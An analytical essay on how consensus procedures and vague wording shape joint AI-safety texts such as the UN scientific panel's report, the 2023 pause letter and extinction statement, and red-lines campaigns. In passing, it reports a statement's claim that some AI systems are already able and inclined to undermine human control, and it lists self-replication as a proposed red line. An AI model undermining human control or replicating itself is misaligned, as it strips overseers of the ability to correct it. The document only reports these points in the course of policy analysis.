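In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI to write a yearly report on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI outside the military. Its 40 members serve in a personal capacity. The founding resolution, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), allows no more than two members of the same nationality or affiliation and provides for two co-chairs and up to three vice-chairs. It contains no rule for deciding what goes into the report or for recording dissent.

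In *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, Tony Oweke attributes this gap to the need for agreement. He represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI before he joined the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. He writes that governments could not agree on detailed principles for the panel and settled for a vague resolution because it was politically expedient. Developing countries wanted governments to have a limited role in guiding the panel, while richer countries opposed any channel for government influence. The chairs and vice-chairs therefore had to work out the rules themselves. The General Assembly adopted the resolution by consensus, so if Oweke is right, this is a fairly clear case of dilution for reasons unrelated to evidence.

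The members of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI first met in March 2026 and finished a preliminary report about three months later, after a three-day meeting in person and more than 60 meetings online. The panel (2026) presents the report as "a broad consensus among its members" and adds that "no member is expected to endorse every single point". The members affirm their "broad, but not unilateral, agreement", where "unilateral" is presumably a mistake for "unanimous".

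UN officials could not formally block a finding. According to the UN's *FAQ* on the panel, its findings are not "subject to UN review or approval". Three people from the United Nations University helped with editing and drafting, but they answered to the panel on content. The resolution lets governments discuss the panel's work but not approve it. By contrast, governments approve the summaries of the UN's climate panel, the IPCC, line by line.

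Maria Ressa, the Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize winner who chairs the panel with Bengio, gave the fullest public hint of how broad the consensus had to be. The National, an Abu Dhabi newspaper, paraphrased her as saying at the launch that the panel had deliberately been cautious and had required a broad scientific consensus before including findings. She may have meant that most of the 40 members had to agree, or that researchers in general already did. A claim could pass one test and fail the other if, for example, the whole panel found a new study convincing before other researchers had time to check it.

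The executive summary relies on "one study" for its estimate that the length of certain software tasks AI can complete doubles every four to seven months, which suggests that agreement across the field was not always necessary. The members may have agreed only that the study was good enough to cite.

The ban on prescribing policy also did not keep advice out entirely. A committee that may not recommend a policy can still describe a problem in a way that leaves few alternatives. The resolution asks for a "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" report, but according to the executive summary, closing the gaps it identifies requires "sustained investment in Member State capacity". The National wrote that the report "urged governments to strengthen international co-operation".

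The first *Singapore Consensus* used a similar standard. The drafters also consulted a steering committee and revised the text over several rounds, so objectors had several chances to speak up and the drafters could look for wording that satisfied them. But unless somebody counts the objections, the drafters have to judge when agreement is broad enough. They may sensibly give more weight to an objection from a specialist, but they may also be tempted to do so for a company they want on the list.

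Governments can require clearer rules. The EU, for example, has a scientific panel that helps enforce its AI Act. Under the implementing rules in *Scientific panel of independent experts* (2025), the panel adopts its rules of procedure by simple majority. Those rules of procedure must cover voting and the use of a silence procedure, in which a proposal passes unless someone objects by a deadline.

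### Did the UN panel smooth over its disagreements?

A week after the UN panel's report came out, five researchers at Umeå University in Sweden accused it of hiding disagreement. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, argue that 40 experts from different disciplines and regions are bound to disagree, and that much of an independent panel's value lies in making this visible. They think the report instead offers "a smoothed broad consensus" and notes only that no member endorses every point. (The panel's own wording is milder, since it says only that members are not *expected* to endorse every point.)

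They also argue that the panel has an explicit mandate to document disagreement. The panel describes its mandate this way, but the General Assembly's resolution asks only for assessments "synthesizing and analysing existing research". If the panel fell short, it failed to meet its own description of its job rather than the terms governments set.

The executive summary partly supports the criticism. It often says what AI "may" or "could" do and notes gaps in the evidence, but it never presents two competing scientific positions. On AI agents, for example, it gives the past rate of progress and describes what will happen if that rate continues. Five months earlier, the second *International AI Safety Report*, which Bengio also chaired, had treated a slowdown as one of three plausible outcomes.

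Still, Tucker and colleagues don't identify any view that a member held and the panel left out. The members may have disagreed less than outsiders would expect. They also had only three months, and explaining a disagreement fairly takes longer than finding a sentence both sides can tolerate, so haste could have kept disagreements out of the text even if nobody was trying to hide them.

Another of their complaints is hard to reconcile with the idea that objectors weakened the text. They cannot see why the report emphasizes frontier AI and catastrophic risk, and they note that this emphasis matches the research agendas of some of the panel's most prominent members. If every member had been able to strike out what they disliked, a contested warning about catastrophe should have been among the first passages cut. But the executive summary contains the warning that the gap between AI's capabilities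 and the methods for managing its risks "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". Both complaints could be right if influential members kept their own strong claims in the draft while other members' doubts went unrecorded, which would be a serious problem but a different one from dilution.

The Umeå researchers want the panel to publish its threshold for consensus, its method for handling minority positions, summaries of its meetings and its responses to expert feedback. Where no consensus exists, they want it to present the competing views and the basis for each. These requests are reasonable, and they don't come from opponents of the panel, since one of the five researchers, Virginia Dignum, sat on the UN advisory body that recommended creating it.

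They also ask whether governments filter the panel's reports, as they do the IPCC's summaries. The UN's FAQ, which predates the report, partly answers this by ruling out UN review or approval, but it doesn't explain how members settle disagreements among themselves. The panel will have another chance to explain this in its next annual report, which is due to inform a UN meeting in New York in May 2027, according to the web page for the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report*.

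### Counting votes

At the Asilomar conference in California in January 2017, participants voted on the text. The organiser, the non-profit Future of Life Institute, compiled a list of opinions from existing reports on how society should manage AI, turned it into draft principles and surveyed the participants before they arrived. At the conference, small groups discussed the principles and suggested changes, which sometimes left several versions of the same principle. The institute then surveyed everyone on each version and kept only the principles that at least 90 per cent supported, which left 23.

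When participants vote on several versions of a passage, objections can defeat a strong version while a softer one passes, so the group does not have to choose between the original wording and nothing. Nobody has to bargain either, because participants can support every version they find acceptable.

One of the surviving principles is that, because there is no consensus, people should avoid strong assumptions about the upper limits of future AI. This neatly records a disagreement as advice, but the method only works when people who disagree about the facts can agree on how to act in the meantime.

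The vote left a good deal of power with the organisers, who chose the participants and compiled the first list. The final list does not distinguish between principles with 91 per cent support and those with 100 per cent. The thousands of people who signed it later could only accept or decline the whole list.

In *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*, Morse, Trager and Lall (2025) recommended a committee of 15 to 20 experts without direct ties to industry or government, with a council of 40 member states above it. The experts would write the annual report, and their text would stand unless two-thirds of the states voted to amend it. Any single state could add a footnote of dissent, which Morse, Trager and Lall compare to the reservations that countries attach to treaties.

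If all 40 states voted, an amendment would need 27 votes, so 14 states could block any change to the experts' wording. But the council would also have to approve the finished report, by two-thirds if it could not reach consensus, so 14 states could also reject the report. A bloc too small to pass an amendment could therefore threaten to reject the report unless the experts changed the wording themselves. The rules would have to let the experts publish a rejected report to remove this threat.

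The report would require consensus among the experts, which could limit it to claims they all accept. Morse and colleagues try to prevent this with a norm that the report should include "all credible positions on an issue". An expert who disagrees with a claim could then ask for another view to appear beside it instead of asking for the claim to be cut. But if the experts disagreed about which positions were credible, one of them could still hold up the report by refusing to include a rival view.

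The proposal also includes councils of industry and civil society representatives, which could add footnotes only if all their members agreed. A small start-up on the industry council could therefore veto a footnote that every large AI company wanted.

Morse and colleagues defend voting mainly for its speed, since a report that must be written and approved within a year leaves little time for the IPCC's consensus procedure. The General Assembly kept the yearly deadline but created no council of states, so governments could neither amend the report nor add footnotes. This probably made the panel more independent. It may also have spared readers some confusion, because a political objection in a government's footnote can look like scientific doubt.

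### What an endorsement disclaimer does to a veto

Suppose a member of the UN panel objects to one sentence in a draft. If readers will assume that every listed member endorses the whole report, she must leave or appear to support a claim she rejects. Her threat to leave is therefore credible, and the co-chairs may cut the sentence to keep her. But if the report contains a notice that members need not endorse every point, she can stay without misleading anyone. Leaving over one sentence would then look excessive, so the co-chairs can keep the sentence.

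With such a disclaimer, readers can't tell how much support any particular claim has. Imagine a report with 100 findings and 40 members, each of whom rejects five. Every member agrees with 95 per cent of the report, which most people would call a broad consensus. But if the rejections are spread evenly over the same ten findings, only half the panel supports each of those ten. The disclaimer would still be accurate, even though the ten contested findings might well be the ones readers cared about most.

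The wording of a disclaimer determines how much agreement a person's listing implies. The UN panel's members still affirm that they broadly agree with the findings, so a member who rejected most of them would be misleading the public. The disclaimer in the *International AI Safety Report* is broader and doesn't commit anyone listed to agreeing with even most of the text.

The philosopher and historian of biology John Beatty described an earlier case in *Masking Disagreement among Experts* (2006). In the 1950s a panel of American geneticists had to recommend a maximum acceptable dose of radiation. The members disagreed, and their worries about their credibility and authority affected how much of the disagreement they reported. Beatty distinguishes what each member of a group believes from the position they jointly accept in public. Readers of a disclaimer like the UN's learn that some disagreement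 exists, but not what it is about, how many members share it or how much it matters.

In *Scientific conclusions need not be accurate, justified, or believed by their authors* (2021), Haixin Dang and Liam Kofi Bright partly defend texts that their authors don't fully believe. They argue that a published result contributes to a collective inquiry in which other scientists will test it, and that science as a whole does better if researchers can put forward conclusions before they are sure of them. Their example is the early work of the physicist William H. Bragg, which they think broke the usual norms for assertion but was still good science.

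The argument suits a research agenda quite well. If a contributor to the *Singapore Consensus* doubts that a line of research will succeed, listing it does little harm, because other researchers can try it and find out. The argument is much less convincing for an assessment report. A minister who reads that AI may cause catastrophic harm can't test the claim, and the names on the report are a large part of the reason to believe it. If the people named don't believe it, the report has misled the minister about the strength of expert opinion, even if a notice on page 6 warned that they might not.

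Dissent notes avoid much of this problem because they confine the doubt to a particular passage. If a report with 40 contributors has two notes, readers can reasonably put more trust in the rest, provided that contributors were free to add notes. Dissenters have to put their objection in writing and may have to defend it to colleagues or to the government that nominated them, so some will prefer a vague disclaimer. Without any notes, a reader can't easily tell whether people agreed or just kept their objections to themselves.

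A simpler remedy would be to publish the level of support for each main finding without naming anyone. This would show readers where the group divided, and no member would have to dissent in public. The Asilomar organisers had already collected the levels of support to apply their threshold.

### Who has a veto, and who can only leave

None of the four procedures that produced a text gave individuals a formal right to remove a passage. At Asilomar, slightly more than a tenth of the participants could remove one by acting together. Under the 2024 rules for the *International AI Safety Report*, even a unanimous advisory panel could not overrule the chair. The clearest individual veto is in the Oxford proposal, which would have required consensus among the experts. The UN never put that proposal into practice.

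Policy papers in journals are a partial exception. Journals such as *Science* require every listed author to approve the manuscript, so an author who objects to a passage can withhold their name but cannot force a change to the text. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* had 25 authors. If one had rejected a paragraph, the other 24 could have kept it and published without that person. They would have had to give way only if keeping that person as an author mattered more to them than keeping the paragraph.

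In workshop statements, and in any letter the convener is still willing to change, participants whose names the convener badly wants can have a passage removed. Others who object can only withdraw.

Members of the UN panel are in an intermediate position. The panel's founding resolution gives them no veto, and the disclaimer makes it harder to threaten to leave over a detail. But the General Assembly chose them partly for geographical balance, so some would be harder to lose than others. The panel has two members from China and two from the United States. If both Chinese members had threatened to resign over a passage, the co-chairs would have had a strong reason to change it. A threat from one of the many European members would probably have counted for less. Four members work mainly for large American technology companies, according to Oweke, and their departure might please critics who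 worry about the industry's influence.

A successful threat is also hard to detect afterwards, because the passage disappears from the draft and the person who objected to it appears on the final list with everyone else.

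## What drafters, signatories and refusers say happened

Often only the people who draft, sign or refuse a joint text know what it lost in drafting. Some of their frankest accounts concern two short texts from 2023. In March, the Future of Life Institute organised an open letter calling for a six-month pause. In May, the Center for AI Safety released a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

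### Cutting objections in advance

It is not entirely clear who started the May sentence. David Krueger, a machine learning professor at the University of Montreal, told a Canadian parliamentary committee that he "initiated" it. The Center for AI Safety doesn't mention him in its press release, and Roose interviewed only the Center's director, Dan Hendrycks, about its origin. Both accounts could be true, because one person can suggest a statement and another can organise it. But Krueger mentioned his role in passing and did not say whether he also wrote the sentence. Roose reports that Geoffrey Hinton and a few others saw it first, but not whether any of them asked for changes.

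When the statement came out, Hendrycks told Meyer it was so short because people object to small details. He is unlikely to have misremembered so soon, and he had little reason to invent the explanation. Columbia Journalism Review reported that the signatories had limited themselves to 22 words because they didn't necessarily agree on the threat or the remedy, but according to Hendrycks, the Center had made that choice for them.

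The phrase "small details" understates what the Center left out, which included the March letter's main demand, a six-month moratorium. The heads of the leading AI companies had not signed that letter because of this demand. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind later told an interviewer that the moratorium would not have helped. The whole world, including China, would have had to stop, and he asked who would have monitored it. He added that chips would have kept improving during a long pause, so many more people could have built dangerous systems when it ended.

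Other people objected to details. An anonymous commenter on an online forum about AI risk thought a six-month pause would be pretty good, and would have signed a letter that argued only for that. The commenter declined to sign the March letter because it also had material "tacked on" about auditing, liability and public funding. The Center avoided both kinds of objection by leaving out policy altogether.

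The statement also left out policies that some of its signatories supported. According to Roose, Sam Altman and two other OpenAI executives had proposed an international AI safety organisation and cooperation between the leading companies in a blog post the week before. Altman had also backed government licences for the makers of the most powerful models. The lack of policies in the statement therefore doesn't show that he would have refused to sign one that included some, though other people might have refused to sign one that included his. In *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023), Seth Lazar, Jeremy Howard and Arvind Narayanan argued that the regulations industry leaders had proposed would further cement their power. Each signatory may support many policies without there being any that all of them accept.

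Meyer suspected that the company heads liked the lack of detail because it left their options open. Altman's earlier proposals are some evidence against this, although a company may find it easier to support rules it has suggested itself.

The Center put much of what it kept out of the sentence into documents that nobody else had to sign. The preamble on its web page acknowledges a broad range of other "important and urgent risks", and DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) describes it as more than twice as long as the statement. The Los Angeles Times' *Prominent AI leaders warn of ‘risk of extinction’ from new technology* (2023) reports that the Center also listed eight categories of risk, including AI-designed chemical weapons and personalised disinformation. Bova's *Read This Terrifying One-Sentence Statement About AI's Threat to Humanity* reports that Hendrycks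 sent journalists his own account of how AI could cause large-scale harm.

The fixed wording also excluded points that signatories wanted to include. Hassabis said that he thought long and hard before signing and would have liked a sentence on the benefits of AI. He signed anyway because he thought credible people needed to oppose the idea that there was no risk at all. If the Center had negotiated with him, it might have had to add his sentence, and then perhaps another on present-day harms for someone else.

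Krueger's position is now far stronger than the text he says he initiated. Krueger (2026), in *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority*, calls for an international ban on developing more powerful AI systems and writes that human extinction could be more likely than not. His views may have hardened since 2023, so this does not prove that he held back then. He also told the Canadian committee that extinction had been a taboo subject for most of his career and that researchers feared for their jobs if they raised it. The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* gives a similar reason for the sentence, that people found such concerns difficult to voice. A mild sentence with hundreds of signatures probably makes those concerns easier to voice than a demand for a ban with a dozen would. On this account, the conveners got the sentence they wanted, whatever they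 privately thought governments should do.

### What signatories thought they were signing

Two days after the sentence came out, the security expert Bruce Schneier, who had signed it, rejected the usual reading of it. He wrote in *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI* that he did not think AI posed a risk of human extinction. He had taken the sentence to mean that AI deserved as much effort as future pandemics, which he considered "a really low bar", and the headlines surprised him. He ended by telling himself not to sign group statements.

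Schneier is a good witness, since he wrote within days and admitted that he should have paid more attention to the word "extinction". But he hadn't noticed that he was making a claim he disliked, so his case is not one of compromise. He also agreed with much of Lazar, Howard and Narayanan's criticism of the statement, including their view that more urgent risks deserved more weight. Since a signatory and three critics had similar opinions about AI, the list of names is a poor guide to who believed what.

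Unlike Schneier, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who expects advanced AI to kill everyone unless governments stop it, knew that he was signing alongside people who disagreed with him about the danger. In Fast Company's *What is the real point of all these letters warning about AI*, he called the sentence "a tent large enough to include me" and said it sounded true both to people who thought the problem was more or less under control and to people who expected the worst.

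O'Callahan (2023), a Google employee writing in a personal capacity, explains in *Why I Signed The "Pause" Letter* that he signed the March letter because he agreed with it and thought the actions it recommended would very likely do good. He was not confident that a pause would happen.

Some other signatories also signed a demand stronger than their own view, as Danny Sawyer of Google did in 2026. Two students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology questioned 37 of the experts who signed the letter, and many of them neither expected a pause nor advocated one. Some hoped to give cautious developers an excuse to slow down, and others hoped to hurry regulators or alert the public. All of them thought that companies were developing and releasing advanced AI in an inappropriate and potentially very dangerous way. The 37 are a tiny share of the letter's signatories, and those who agreed to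 talk may not have been typical.

Max Tegmark, who organised the letter, told The Guardian (2023) six months later that he too had not expected it to stop companies from working on more powerful models. This recollection suited him, because companies had not stopped, but it agrees with what the 37 signatories said. If he never expected a pause, he had less reason to soften the demand until companies would accept it.

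### Too strong for some and too weak for others

In *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, Yudkowsky (2023) wrote that he had refused to sign the March letter because he thought it understated the danger and asked for too little. He also wrote that a six-month moratorium would be better than none and that he respected everyone who had signed.

Two months later, Yudkowsky signed the much milder sentence. If the two texts differed only in strength, someone who found the letter too weak should also have refused the sentence. He probably signed the sentence because, unlike the letter, it didn't propose a remedy. People can object to six months as too short or too long, and by signing the letter he might have seemed to accept that it was about right.

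Altman and Hassabis had rejected the letter for quite different reasons, yet they signed the sentence too. Dropping the demand therefore gained signatures from both ends of the range of opinion. Shortening the pause from six months to three might have won over a few cautious people, but Yudkowsky would have liked it even less. A convener who wants broad support can do better by deleting a demand than by softening it, so the most cautious participants may not be responsible for every deletion.

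Refusals like Yudkowsky's are useful because they show limits that are not visible in a finished text, but few people explain theirs so clearly. *On the FLI open letter*, a round-up of reactions to the March text, records that some people announced that they had not signed without saying why. Others were not free to say much at the time. Hinton did not sign the March letter, and Meyer notes that he had avoided criticising any company while he worked for Google. In March, people could have mistaken his silence for disagreement or lack of interest.

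A missing signature can mean even less when a convener draws attention to it. The Center for AI Safety pointed out in its press release that Meta's leaders had not signed the May sentence, and Roose noted that Yann LeCun, who led Meta's AI research, was also missing. Neither reported a reason from Meta. The Center may have meant only to inform journalists, but its remark also showed other companies that people would notice if they didn't sign. Such pressure can add signatures without changing anyone's mind.

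Public critics of the statement did not necessarily refuse to sign it, since some may never have been invited. In *Existential Risk?*, the computer scientist Andrew Ng rejected the idea that AI could plausibly wipe out humanity, while expressing respect for some of the scientists who had signed. Lazar, Howard and Narayanan complained that a global priority should be urgent as well as important, that the statement omitted climate change, and that it focused on extinction. The Center could easily have added climate change, but removing the focus on extinction would have defeated the statement's purpose.

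Conveners can also support a statement by citing the work of researchers who have not agreed to it, and those researchers cannot prevent this by refusing to sign. Four experts whose work was cited in the March letter voiced concern about this, according to Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*.

### Chinese and Western scientists in the same room

The International Dialogues on AI Safety are meetings at which Chinese and Western scientists write joint statements. They met at Ditchley Park in 2023, in Beijing and Venice in 2024 and in Shanghai in 2025. The accounts that organisers, hosts and participants published afterwards mostly describe the result, though the meetings should offer plenty of evidence about compromise because the participants come from rival countries and have only a few days to agree.

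The Center for Human-Compatible AI quotes each of the four Ditchley Park conveners separately. The two Chinese conveners emphasized cooperation. Ya-Qin Zhang wanted governments and companies to invest heavily in safety research, and Andrew Yao wanted the world to work together. Yoshua Bengio asked developers to show that their approach was safe before training and deploying a system, and Stuart Russell said that developers who couldn't show this must not build or deploy one.

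The proposals in the agreed statement include the investment Zhang wanted and much of what Bengio and Russell wanted. By signing, Yao and Zhang endorsed tougher regulation than they had mentioned to the press. They may have supported it all along, or accepted it in return for something else. Bengio spoke of demonstrating safety *before* training, but under the statement developers of the most advanced models would do so *during* training and before deployment. This small softening could be the result of a compromise, or Bengio may just have been speaking loosely.

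The Center also printed the English and Chinese versions together without saying which came first, who translated it or which prevails where they differ. In the English version, AI "may pose" an existential risk in the coming decades, while in the Chinese it *will*. The English version has that developers "should" satisfy regulators that their systems won't cross certain red lines, but under the Chinese wording they *must* prove this to obtain the regulators' approval.

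The Chinese text is stronger, even though one might expect political caution to weaken it. A translator may have made both wording choices without much thought, so they are weak evidence of what the Chinese participants wanted. But signatories who read only one version agreed to something slightly different from those who read only the other.

The main account of the Venice meeting is *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* by Nathan Gardels, a co-founder of the Berggruen Institute, which hosted the meeting in its building. Gardels praises the statement as the group's most substantive consensus so far and prints its recommendations in full, but he doesn't describe how the scientists reached them. He also places the first meeting at Bletchley Park instead of Ditchley Park, which suggests that he knew the earlier meetings only at second hand. He gives the place and year of the Beijing meeting and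 the red lines in its statement, but doesn't describe how the participants agreed on them.

Concordia AI's *Special Edition* is better sourced on the Shanghai statement, because the organisation's chief executive, Brian Tse, took part in the four-day meeting and signed the result. It notes that earlier statements had treated the risks as largely in the future, while the new one described some AI systems as already able and inclined to undermine human control. It does not report who proposed this change or whether anyone resisted it. None of these three accounts names a subject that the participants agreed to leave out.

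Participants have good reasons for saying so little. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) report in *How Some of China’s Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety* that the former vice foreign minister Fu Ying, the policy scholar Xue Lan and Yao belong to an association that represents China in international discussions of AI safety. The association's exact relationship with the government is unclear, but Xue advises the State Council, China's cabinet. These participants could lose influence at home if they described what they had conceded to foreigners. They also benefit when the agreement looks solid, since Singer and colleagues think that the presence of leading Chinese figures in such international efforts helped to make AI safety a respectable policy subject in China. Western conveners have a similar interest in discretion because they want the next meeting to happen.

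### What the writers of long reports could add

A lead writer on an assessment report or research agenda has a different experience to report, because many of the objections arrive as written comments. The official description of the *International AI Safety Report* states a policy, that the writers took up comments "where appropriate". A more useful account for studying dilution would follow one comment from a company or a government's nominee and show what the writers did to the sentence it concerned. Maria Ressa went a little further than describing procedure when she said that the UN panel had deliberately been cautious, but she did not name a finding that the panel left out.

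Even a candid lead writer could explain only the changes that people asked for openly. A contributor who works for an AI company might present a commercial objection as a scientific one, and the writer might accept it in good faith. People who abandoned a draft would often know more about what it had lost. Reporters usually start from the names on the finished text, so they seldom find these people.

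## Wording that signatories can read differently

Drafters can use strategically ambiguous wording to win signatures from people who disagree. Three theories from outside the study of AI explain why such wording is useful, but they differ on which words should remain in the final text.

### Three theories of useful vagueness

In 1984 the communication scholar Eric Eisenberg argued that clarity is not a sensible standard for judging how people in organisations communicate, because they have several goals that often conflict. *The co-presence of clarity and ambiguity in strategic corporate communication* quotes him as saying that they try "to satisfy rather than to maximize" any one goal. A convener who wants both a firm demand and many signatories would therefore settle for enough of each. Eisenberg thought that strategic ambiguity creates "unified diversity" by letting people with different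 aims work together. It also makes change easier, since a group can reinterpret a loose goal without admitting that it has changed its mind. Ambiguity protects people who already have status, too, because audiences interpret a vague statement according to what they already think of the speaker. On this account, drafters would probably keep abstract words, especially if those words leave powerful participants free to carry on as before.

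In *Incompletely Theorized Agreements*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (1995) describes how judges who disagree about first principles still decide cases by agreeing on an outcome and a narrow reason for it. When an abstraction divides them, they move to something more particular. In *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement*, he extends the idea to democratic discussion. Applied to a joint text, the idea implies that drafters would keep the concrete measure and drop the grand justification, which is nearly the opposite of Eisenberg's account.

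One demand in the 2023 Ditchley Park statement fits Sunstein's pattern. The signatories called on leading developers to spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety, but did not explain why a third. Someone who expects AI to escape human control and someone who mainly wants dependable products could each accept the figure for reasons the other rejects. But Sunstein (2007), in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements in Constitutional Law*, also recognises agreements on abstract wording, such as freedom of speech. If very general and very specific wording can both survive drafting, the argument that connects them is the part most likely to be lost.

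In *Institutional Ecology, 'Translations' and Boundary Objects* (1989), Star and Griesemer studied the amateurs and professionals who worked with a zoology museum in Berkeley between 1907 and 1939. They used the term "boundary object" for something flexible enough to suit different groups but stable enough for all of them to recognise. A dead bird meant one thing to an amateur birdwatcher and another to a professional biologist. Star complained in *Ceci n’est pas un objet-frontière !* (2010) that later scholars had concentrated on this flexibility and neglected the rest of the idea, including how people move between a loose shared version of an object and the tailored versions they use in their own work. If she is right, the terms most useful to a mixed group are those that each faction has already defined precisely for itself, rather than vague phrases that nobody has defined.

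### "Global priority"

In its 2023 one-sentence statement, the Center for AI Safety called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a "global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Readers can find that comparison alarming or reassuring. The Center's press release headline put the risk "on Scale with Nuclear War". Schneier, who signed the statement without believing in the extinction risk, took the comparison to mean a risk "worth taking seriously, but not something to panic over". He could not have signed a more precise version stating, for example, that AI is at least as likely as nuclear war to cause human extinction this century.

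The word "priority" also leaves open what should be done. The head of an AI company could take it to mean more safety research and closer cooperation between laboratories, while Eliezer Yudkowsky could take it to mean a treaty that stops development. Governments cannot follow both readings, because only one allows the companies to keep training larger models. DW pointed out on the day of release that the sentence did not specify who should be responsible for reducing the risk. If the signatories had asked governments to spend as much on preventing AI disasters as on preparing for pandemics, they would have committed to a position on who should act and how much to spend.

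No profession has its own technical definition of a global priority, so the phrase fits Eisenberg's theory better than Star and Griesemer's.

### "Red lines"

Several groups have working definitions of a red line, but these differ. ARTICLE 19 (2024), a free-expression organisation, writes about red lines on the *use* of AI, while many AI safety researchers mean a limit on what a system can do by itself. A model that could copy itself onto other computers, but never has, would cross a line on abilities but not one on use. Scoring citizens with simple software could put a police force over a line on use, even if it owned no advanced AI.

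The consequences of crossing a line also vary between statements. The table compares the Ditchley Park statement with three later texts: IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Venice dialogue, 2024), the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* (September 2025), and the *Singapore Consensus* (2026).

| Text | Where the lines are | What a red line requires |
|---|---|---|
| Ditchley Park (2023) | The signatories name none | Immediate termination of the system and all its copies |
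| Venice (2024) | Examples in the earlier Beijing statement | Developers must show that their systems will not cross it |
| Global Call (2025) | Only examples, in a separate FAQ | A ban "under any circumstances" |
| *Singapore Consensus* (2026) | Risk thresholds, often based on tests of models | "specific action such as mitigation" |

The four conveners of the Ditchley Park meeting also sat on the steering committee for the 2026 *Singapore Consensus*. Under the Ditchley Park wording, a developer would have to shut down a model that crossed a line, whereas the Singapore wording might only require added safeguards. Bengio and colleagues write that thresholds can serve as "early warnings or red lines". They may have meant safeguards for the warnings and something stricter for the lines, but they do not separate the two.

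The standard of proof is just as open to interpretation. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence*, from the March 2024 meeting in Beijing, requires developers to show convincingly that their systems will not cross a red line. The scientists suggest "rigorous empirical evaluations, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs". A company could offer the tests it already runs as evidence. Someone at Stuart Russell's research centre, which aims at "provably beneficial systems", could reasonably insist on a proof, which nobody can yet supply for a large language model. If the signatories had required proof, they would in effect have called for a ban on the most advanced systems.

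### The Global Call and its missing lines

Two non-profits, the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA) and The Future Society, lead the Global Call for AI Red Lines, which they launched at the United Nations with more than 200 signatories. The call urges governments to agree by the end of 2026 on red lines that are "operational, with robust enforcement mechanisms", but it does not specify any red lines.

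The FAQ on the campaign's website lists examples of red lines, including bans on giving AI authority over nuclear launches, on mass surveillance and on systems that replicate themselves without permission. According to the launch announcement, *Global Call for AI Red Lines Signed by Nobel Laureates*, Arthur Grimonpont drafted the FAQ and three other people revised it. The organisers add that the campaign does not focus on endorsing any specific line and that "scientific-diplomatic dialogues" will have to settle the definitions. They also say the answers may not reflect every signatory's views, so the examples commit the organisers at most.

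Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist of OpenAI, and Thibaut Bruttin, the head of Reporters Without Borders, both signed the call for AI red lines. Bruttin could read it as a demand to outlaw certain uses of AI, such as mass disinformation, while Pachocki could read it as a demand to extend thresholds like OpenAI's to everyone. The organisers encourage the second reading by citing OpenAI's safety framework as an early version of red lines. Under that framework, the company must halt development of a model with critical cyber abilities until it has specified good enough safeguards. But the call's FAQ defines red lines as bans on things too dangerous to permit "under any circumstances", which would rule out resuming development once safeguards are specified. *Extreme risks AI parliamentary role in setting limits*, a 2026 event notice from the Inter-Parliamentary Union, also describes the call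 as a demand for "categorical prohibitions". A precise prohibition of that kind could oblige a company to abandon a model even if its own scientists thought they had made it safe.

After the launch, Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, who directs CeSIA, explained the omission in an online discussion. He thought including a specific line would have been "likely suicidal for the whole project". He also said the core team had been too unsure of the wording and that he had judged some versions worse than useless. Only the first reason, the fear of losing the project's support, points to dilution.

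The organisers present the result as a strength. In the FAQ, they describe red lines as feasible because they are "the lowest common denominator on which states can agree".

### "Human control"

The call's signatories warn that people may lose "meaningful human control" of AI. Segerie said the team hesitated for some time over the word "extinction" and decided not to centre the message on it, because most of the heads of state and organisations would not have signed. He argued that loss of control is a precursor to most of the worst outcomes, and said early feedback suggested that policymakers found it more concrete.

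"Human control" is not a very concrete term. It can mean that a person approves each important decision, or that people can stop the system when they want to. An AI agent that works alone for a week but has a reliable off switch is under control only in the second sense. At a UN Security Council session in the week of the launch, France's representative ruled out giving life-or-death decisions to weapons operating without any human control, a position that concerns particular decisions in war. Two months earlier, the Chinese premier, Li Qiang, had argued that humanity should always control AI, and in the same week as Li's remarks Geoffrey Hinton told Chinese officials that it "must remain under human control", as Concordia AI reports. Hinton fears systems that escape everyone's control, but an official could use the same words to mean that the authorities should control AI.

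The 2026 *Singapore Consensus* defines control as "Monitoring a system after it has been created and intervening where needed", without mentioning a human. Bengio and colleagues report that developers increasingly use AI systems to oversee other AI systems. An engineer could count that as control, but a diplomat who wanted a person in charge would not.

A precise version might require developers to be able to shut down every copy of a model within an hour. Companies that release their models for anyone to download could not comply. One of them, the Chinese developer Z.ai, has signed the Global Call.

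### "Trustworthy, reliable and secure"

The title of the 2026 *Singapore Consensus* refers to AI safety, and its subtitle refers to building a "Trustworthy, Reliable and Secure AI Ecosystem". A company can read the subtitle as describing a product that does what the buyer expects and resists hackers. The executive summary supports this reading by treating doubts about the reliability, security and trustworthiness of AI agents as a barrier to their adoption. A researcher worried about catastrophe can take "trustworthy" to mean that a system will not harm anyone, including people who never chose to use it.

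The readings conflict when a system serves its owner well but endangers other people. An agent that reliably finds flaws in software and keeps its owner's data secure is a good product, but a criminal could do enormous damage with it. Staff from Microsoft, Alibaba and Huawei contributed to the document, as did campaigners from ControlAI and the Future of Life Institute. If they had agreed to put research that protects outsiders ahead of research that makes AI more dependable for buyers, some of the companies would have had to rank their customers second.

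Despite the mild subtitle, Bengio and colleagues warn in the main text that a major biological attack using AI "may be possible within months or years". The subtitle may just have made the project easier for ministries and companies to support.

### Glossaries, verbs and lists

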